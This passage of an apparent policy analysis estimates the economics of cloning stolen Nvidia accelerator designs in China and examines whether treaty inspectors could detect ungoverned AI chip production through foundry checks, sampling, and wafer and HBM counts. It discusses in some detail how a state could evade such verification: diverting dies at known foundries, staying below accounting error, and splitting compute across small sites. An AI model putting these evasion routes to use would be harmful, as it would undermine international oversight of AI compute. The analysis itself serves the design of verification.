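| Only 9,600 wafers are available for either chip | 144,000 | 120,000 | 1.2 |
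| Only 9,600 wafers are available, and clones run at 70% speed | 101,000 | 120,000 | 0.8 |
| Huawei puts four logic dies in each package | 192,000 | 240,000 | 0.8 |

Better yields favour the clone because its dies are larger. If 90% of SMIC's small phone chips worked, instead of the 70% that Epoch AI assumed, a wafer would provide about 38 clones or 53 Ascend 950s, and the clones would be worth about 44% more in total. If only half of the phone chips worked, a wafer would provide four or five clones, or about nine Ascends, and the Ascends would be worth slightly more in total. The clone would break even at a phone-chip yield of about 55% if it ran at full speed, or about 75% if it ran at 80% speed.

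These figures assume that neither company can use a die with a fatal defect. If spare blocks covered half of each die, a wafer would provide about 29 clones or 42 Ascends, and the clone's advantage would rise from 20% to nearly 40%.

The clone's advantage depends on how much HBM the state has per wafer. A wafer's worth of Ascend 950DTs needs 2,400 GB, while a wafer's worth of clones needs 1,200 GB with shorter stacks or 1,800 GB with 24 GB stacks. If the state has less HBM per wafer than the clones need, memory limits the output of both chips and the clone's advantage is largest. With more than 2,400 GB per wafer, memory limits neither chip and the advantage falls to 20%.

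If Huawei's 23 million GB of memory in 2026 were spread over 24,000 wafers, a tenth of China's estimated advanced output, each wafer would get only 960 GB. But Epoch's 2028 figures imply a supply of about 270 million GB. Spread over 120,000 wafers, that would be 2,250 GB each, and the clone's advantage would be about 1.3 times. CXMT is also trying to improve its yields, and according to The Standard it has sent customers a version of its HBM3E with changes meant to make more of the stacks usable. A clone designed to save memory could easily arrive after the memory shortage has ended.

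The clone would take four to six years to reach production, and by then its advantage over Huawei's chips would be small or gone. Huawei plans to raise its chips' throughput per gigabyte from 10.4 in 2026 to 18.8 in 2029, or about 22% a year. At that rate, it would match the clone's 2.4-fold advantage in about four and a half years and its 1.6-fold advantage in less than two and a half.

If Huawei missed its targets and took five years instead of three to reach the 980's planned ratio, the improvement would be about 12% a year. The 2.4-fold advantage would then last more than seven years and the 1.6-fold advantage four. A clone that arrived in four years with shorter memory stacks would clearly be worth having, at least for training.

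Cloning looks better if the thief steals a more recent design than the H100. Nvidia's B300 has two dies of roughly 800 mm² and eight memory stacks, and performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Its processor would need about 1,940 mm² on N+3, or four dies of about 485 mm². A wafer would provide about eight clones, which together would do roughly twice as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 25 Ascend 950s it could otherwise provide. The B300 clone would do 3.4 times as much per memory stack as the Ascend 950.

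The B300 clone might still have some of this advantage when production began. Epoch guesses that the Ascend 980 will perform 16,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or about 1,000 trillion for every 24 GB of memory. The clone would perform about 1,700 trillion per stack at full speed, or 1,200 trillion at 70% speed. Its advantage would be smaller for 8-bit operations.

The B300 would also be much harder to clone than the H100. The team would have to split each of Nvidia's two dies in half, connect the four pieces, and cool a less efficient version of a chip that already uses more power than the H100.

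A clone is therefore most attractive if a recent design is stolen early, SMIC's yields are good, HBM remains scarce, and Huawei's chips are delayed. Good yields would make those delays less likely, because SMIC also makes Huawei's chips.

### Using stolen designs to improve an Ascend

A state with stolen design files could use parts of the design in its next accelerator instead of copying the whole chip. Its engineers might copy the block-level layout of the arithmetic units, the scheduler that keeps those units busy, or the way the caches share data. The resulting chip would still have its own memory interface, links and firmware.

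SemiAnalysis treated this as a major danger of the 2022 Nvidia theft, arguing that several Chinese companies could apply what they learned to future products and catch up much faster. They would not need the complete RTL for this. The simulation files could show how Nvidia's engineers tested one design choice against another, and the configuration files covered chips that Nvidia would still be selling in 2024.

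Partial copying can also affect far more chips than a clone project would. By the earlier estimates, an H100 redesigned for N+3 would do about 60% more 8-bit arithmetic per square millimetre than the Ascend 950 at full speed. If stolen ideas let Huawei close a third of that gap, it would get 20% more from its silicon. Epoch expects Huawei to make about one million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028. A 20% improvement on that output would add 200,000 H100-equivalents a year without requiring more memory or wafers. That is slightly more than the 192,000 clones in the calculation above.

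The 20% is an invented figure, and the true gain might be much smaller. Part of Nvidia's advantage comes from thousands of small choices that work only in combination, and a copied block may not fit the rest of an Ascend. The engineers would also need two or three years to get a new block into a finished chip, and by then they might have solved the same problem themselves.

Nvidia's instruction set might be more valuable to copy than its circuits. A Chinese designer could try to build an accelerator that ran compiled CUDA programs but had its own layout, memory and link circuits, much as Soviet engineers built the K1801 to run DEC's programs. Stolen compiler code and instruction documents would help a lot. Compiled programs would still depend on the original's instruction timing, as they would on a clone, but the chip would get most of a clone's software benefit without inheriting a processor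 designed for TSMC.

Partial copying is probably a more likely use of stolen design files than cloning, at least in China. The country already has experienced accelerator designers, who can use incomplete files that would be useless to a clone team. They can also put the useful parts into a chip they were going to build anyway, so the state does not have to commit a separate programme and years of scarce engineering time to one old design. A state with a capable foundry but no accelerator designers would have a stronger reason to clone.

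### Chinese policy on foreign chips

The Chinese government wants domestic chips to replace American ones, which makes an H100 clone less attractive than its specifications suggest. A clone might count as domestic production, but it would keep Chinese programmers writing for CUDA instead of helping to improve CANN. It would also be harder to sell abroad, where Nvidia could sue over the stolen design. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is already looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt.

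Chinese companies are shifting toward local chips, as the government wants. In a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, respondents expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on local chips over the next year, up from 30% when surveyed, according to Tom's Hardware.

Beijing has security concerns about Nvidia as well. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slowed-down accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

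If Beijing objected to the possibility of hidden controls in the H20, it would probably object more strongly to a governed accelerator with openly advertised ones. That could make it want an ungoverned alternative sooner, but it would also make it wary of a clone. Engineers could search complete RTL for unwanted functions, but they would have much more trouble proving that a netlist recovered from a chip had none. Using an Ascend chip would avoid most of this work.

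### Buying finished chips

A state that wants computing capacity soon is better off with finished Nvidia chips than with clones. In January 2026, the United States began allowing case-by-case exports of the H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the rules capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use and required independent testing in the United States.

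The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first meaningful deliveries arrived in August. Each approved company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its US licence, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. In November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large imports, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

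Those 600,000 chips equal more than three years of clone production in the calculation above. They already work, and they have almost no governance logic. A government worried about future controls could get more ungoverned computing capacity by approving the imports than by starting a clone programme.

The supply may not last. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, and it has not explained why or for how long, Financial Express reports. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and allowed under US rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The size of the order suggests that they still value Nvidia's software highly.

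Smuggled chips are available immediately but have become expensive. CNA reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,500 per accelerator, including its share of the server.

A clone could be considerably cheaper. With smuggled memory and a 75% packaging yield, each working H100 clone would need about $27,000 of memory and $2,000 of logic dies. Development costs, spread over 192,000 chips, would add at most $3,000 per chip. The total of about $32,000 leaves out packaging, the circuit board and the rest of the server, but these are unlikely to make up the whole difference.

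The price gap is a reason to clone only if it lasts. Beijing could lower the price of an H200 in China almost overnight by releasing the chips in Hong Kong, and a clone programme would be exposed to that risk for years before it sold anything. But if every new foreign accelerator had strong governance logic and the older ones were wearing out, buying foreign chips would no longer provide ungoverned ones, and a clone would have to compete only with the Ascends available at the time.

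## Could inspectors detect ungoverned production?

Inspectors with regular access to a country's foundries and memory factories would have a good chance of noticing the production of 100,000 ungoverned accelerators a year, but they could miss 10,000. They would probably find a secret foundry more easily than secret production at a known one. Detection matters only if the country has promised to make governed chips.

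### Open and secret production

Under export controls, inspectors usually have nothing to detect, because ungoverned production is not hidden. The United States can decide what Nvidia sells to China, but China has not agreed to put governance logic in its own chips, and Huawei openly advertises its Ascend chips. Strong controls could increase open production of ungoverned chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that companies in countries such as France and Israel will have more room to sell alternatives as people come to associate American chips with built-in enforcement.

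If a treaty required governance logic in every new accelerator, an ungoverned Ascend would violate it just as an ungoverned clone would. This would make the inspectors' job easier, because they would only have to find a chip without working governance logic, not prove that anyone had stolen a design.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft of a strict treaty of this general kind, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty would track new AI chips from production onward and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

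### What inspectors could check

Researchers have proposed several overlapping checks:

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry inspections and cameras | Unapproved chips on declared production lines | Production at undeclared sites |
| Design review | Backdoors or weak governance logic in an approved design | Chips made to another design |
| Random chip sampling | Altered chips among the declared ones | Chips that never enter the sampled batches |
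| Chip registries | Registered chips that have disappeared | Chips that nobody registered |
| Wafer and die counts | Dies that go missing between foundry and data centre | Small losses, if yields are uncertain |
| Memory counts | More HBM than the declared accelerators need | Accelerators with ordinary phone memory |
| Equipment tracking | Machines moved to a secret production line | Domestic machines, unless inspectors also monitor their makers |

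*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes stationing inspectors and cameras in foundries, interviewing staff and auditing inventories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using inspections to confirm that a foundry makes only authorised designs or stays under a production cap. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up foundry inspections within a year, assuming the kind of political will the United States had after the September 11 attacks, but they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

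Inspectors could probably find an unapproved design most directly by taking an inventory of masks. Every design needs its own set, probably more than 100 masks for SMIC's N+3 process. But if an ungoverned version differed from the approved one in only a few shapes, inspectors would have to compare the masks with the approved layout.

Someone also has to check that the approved design is sound. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country examine it for backdoors. They want strict security for these reviews, which is warranted because a reviewer who copied the files would have much of what a clone team needs.

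### Sampling finished chips

Inspectors can also compare finished chips with the approved design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000 and imaging some of those in detail. The chance of selecting at least one bad chip is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of chips sampled and n is the number of bad ones. At one in 1,000, inspectors would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 bad chips, and would almost certainly select at least one of 10,000.

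Detailed imaging is slow, but even if inspectors could image only one chip in 10,000, they would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one of 10,000 bad chips. Imaging should be easier for them than for someone reverse-engineering the chip, because they could compare selected areas with the approved layout. For some mechanisms they could use a simpler test, such as letting a chip's licence expire and checking whether the chip slows down.

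Sampling works only if ungoverned chips are mixed with the declared ones. A foundry making them in secret would have no reason to submit them, so inspectors also need to account for the materials that go into chips.

### Counting wafers, dies and memory

Nuclear inspections offer a model for chip inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) says that states without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check those declarations. Looking for undeclared facilities is a separate task. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre.

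Counting wafers would not be enough, because inspectors also need to know how many dies work. Suppose a country uses 120,000 wafers a year for Huawei's Ascend 950, with 143 dies on each. If the inspectors' yield estimate were wrong by one percentage point, their count would be off by about 170,000 dies, enough for 64,000 accelerators at a 75% packaging yield. Inspectors would have to count working dies after testing and check that the rejected ones were actually defective. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

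Inspectors would also need to follow the dies to the packaging plant. If the governance logic were on a separate chip, as in the FlexHEG design, the main die could be the same in governed and ungoverned accelerators, and inspectors at the foundry would see nothing wrong.

Inspectors could also count HBM stacks, a useful check because HBM has few large uses besides accelerators. If a factory shipped a million stacks and the declared accelerators contained only 800,000, inspectors could ask where the other 200,000 went. Packaging losses would explain some of the difference, so inspectors would need to count failed packages too. The LPDDR memory that Huawei probably uses in the Ascend 950PR would be much harder to account for, because phones and laptops use it in huge quantities.

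### Could a state hide a whole supply chain?

Scher and Thiergart write that "covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult" and that whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. They point out that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips and that governments can track critical equipment, such as EUV lithography machines. Only hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to advanced AI development, chip design or chip fabrication.

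The argument that inspectors could track chipmaking machines is weaker for China than for most countries. SMIC does not need EUV machines for its N+3 process, so inspectors would have to track China's hundreds of older lithography machines, including the ones that make ordinary chips. ASML's sales records would help inspectors track the existing machines, but not those China has begun to build itself. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that customs data do not cover chips made and used in the same country.

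The argument about people is stronger. A secret foundry would need experienced process engineers, and their absence from SMIC or Huawei might be noticeable. Any of them could also reveal the foundry's existence. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government might stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy.

A secret foundry would also be hard to shrink. A plant making enough dies for 100,000 H100 clones a year would process only about 740 wafers a month, but it would still need nearly every type of machine a large foundry has. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can build a covert foundry for the most advanced AI chips today. They expect one to become feasible if progress in algorithms makes smaller numbers of simpler chips dangerous, though even then the foundry should be easier to find than the data centre it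 supplies.

Scher and Thiergart's judgement is therefore convincing for a new, secret supply chain over the next several years. They warn that it might not hold once superintelligent AI arrives, because such AI could find new ways to make advanced chips.

### Diversion inside a known foundry

China already has a foundry, memory factories and packaging plants, so it would not need to build a secret supply chain. It could make ungoverned accelerators in places that inspectors visit. Several reasons for confidence in detection, such as the difficulty of obtaining machines and staff, would no longer apply.

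In the Sophgo affair, TSMC knew exactly how many wafers it had made, but its ordinary business records didn't show that Huawei would get the dies. Treaty inspectors would have better access to a customer's operations than TSMC had, and they would be looking for this kind of deception.

Inspectors would also need authority over the whole site. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated overhead track can carry wafers between two SMIC fabs, which makes them effectively one factory. The United States has blacklisted one building for its work on advanced chips but treats the other as separate. If an inspection agreement covered only the blacklisted building, the track could carry wafers out of the monitored area.

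### How visible a useful quantity would be

The next table shows what making H100 clones on N+3 would require, using the earlier estimates of 15 chips per wafer before packaging and a 75% packaging yield. It assumes China produces 20,000 advanced wafers a month.

| | 10,000 clones | 100,000 clones |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 900 | 8,900 |
| Share of a year's advanced wafers | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| HBM stacks in finished chips | 50,000 | 500,000 |
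| Share of Huawei's Chinese HBM, 2026 | 5% | 52% |
| Share of Huawei's Chinese HBM, 2028 forecast | 0.4% | 4% |
| Power for the data centre | 10–13 MW | 100–130 MW |

In 2026, missing memory would be the clearest sign of ungoverned production, because 100,000 clones would use half of Huawei's supply, and a loss that large would be hard to explain. By 2028, the same number of clones would use only about 4% of the supply. Inspectors could still catch that loss if they counted individual stacks and dies, but probably not if they relied on average yields. With 10,000 clones, the missing material could be smaller than ordinary accounting errors.

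Ascend 950DTs with the same total computing capacity would need about 20% more wafers and 60% more memory, so an indigenous chip would be slightly easier to detect than a clone, at least until Huawei's designs improve.

If inspectors missed the chips during production, they might still find the data centre that uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that examines satellite images. In a small test, it found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Large cooling equipment is the main clue. A clone's higher power use would make the site somewhat easier to find.

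These results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if its owner tried to conceal it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The chips might also be split between sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run spread over 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that progress in decentralised training makes hidden computing capacity harder to find.

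High power use is weak evidence by itself. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and many factories also draw a large, steady load. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as AI training. Power data could help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but Scher and Thiergart reasonably prefer to track the chips from the start.

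Governments would have to decide whether a system that might miss 10,000 accelerators was good enough. They faced a similar choice in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

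### Chips made before the treaty

Existing AI chips that can't be traced could be a larger gap than secret production. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further research to trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A foundry making 192,000 clones a year, the earlier estimate, would need more than five years to produce that many.

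Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records, before the treaty takes effect. They think it could cover most chips fairly easily, because a few large companies own them. But they concede that governments could press companies to falsify records, and that nobody could conclusively prove that governments had no secret data centres. A good census would also help later inspections, because any ungoverned chip missing from it would be suspicious.

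This problem will grow as long as companies keep selling ungoverned chips, although some of today's chips will wear out before governed ones become widespread.

### Open withdrawal

A state could also follow the rules for years and then leave the treaty. A commentary on Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, published on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, gives this as a reason to restrict chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a country that had built its own supply chain could keep making new ones long after it withdrew.

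Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism would stop a state with its own foundries from deciding to make ungoverned chips. Inspectors would know about the withdrawal immediately, so the time other governments would have to respond matters most. If the state already had masks for an ungoverned design, SMIC would need about six months to make the first wafers, and packaging them would take more time. If the state only had to leave out a separate governance chip, it could start with dies it had already made.
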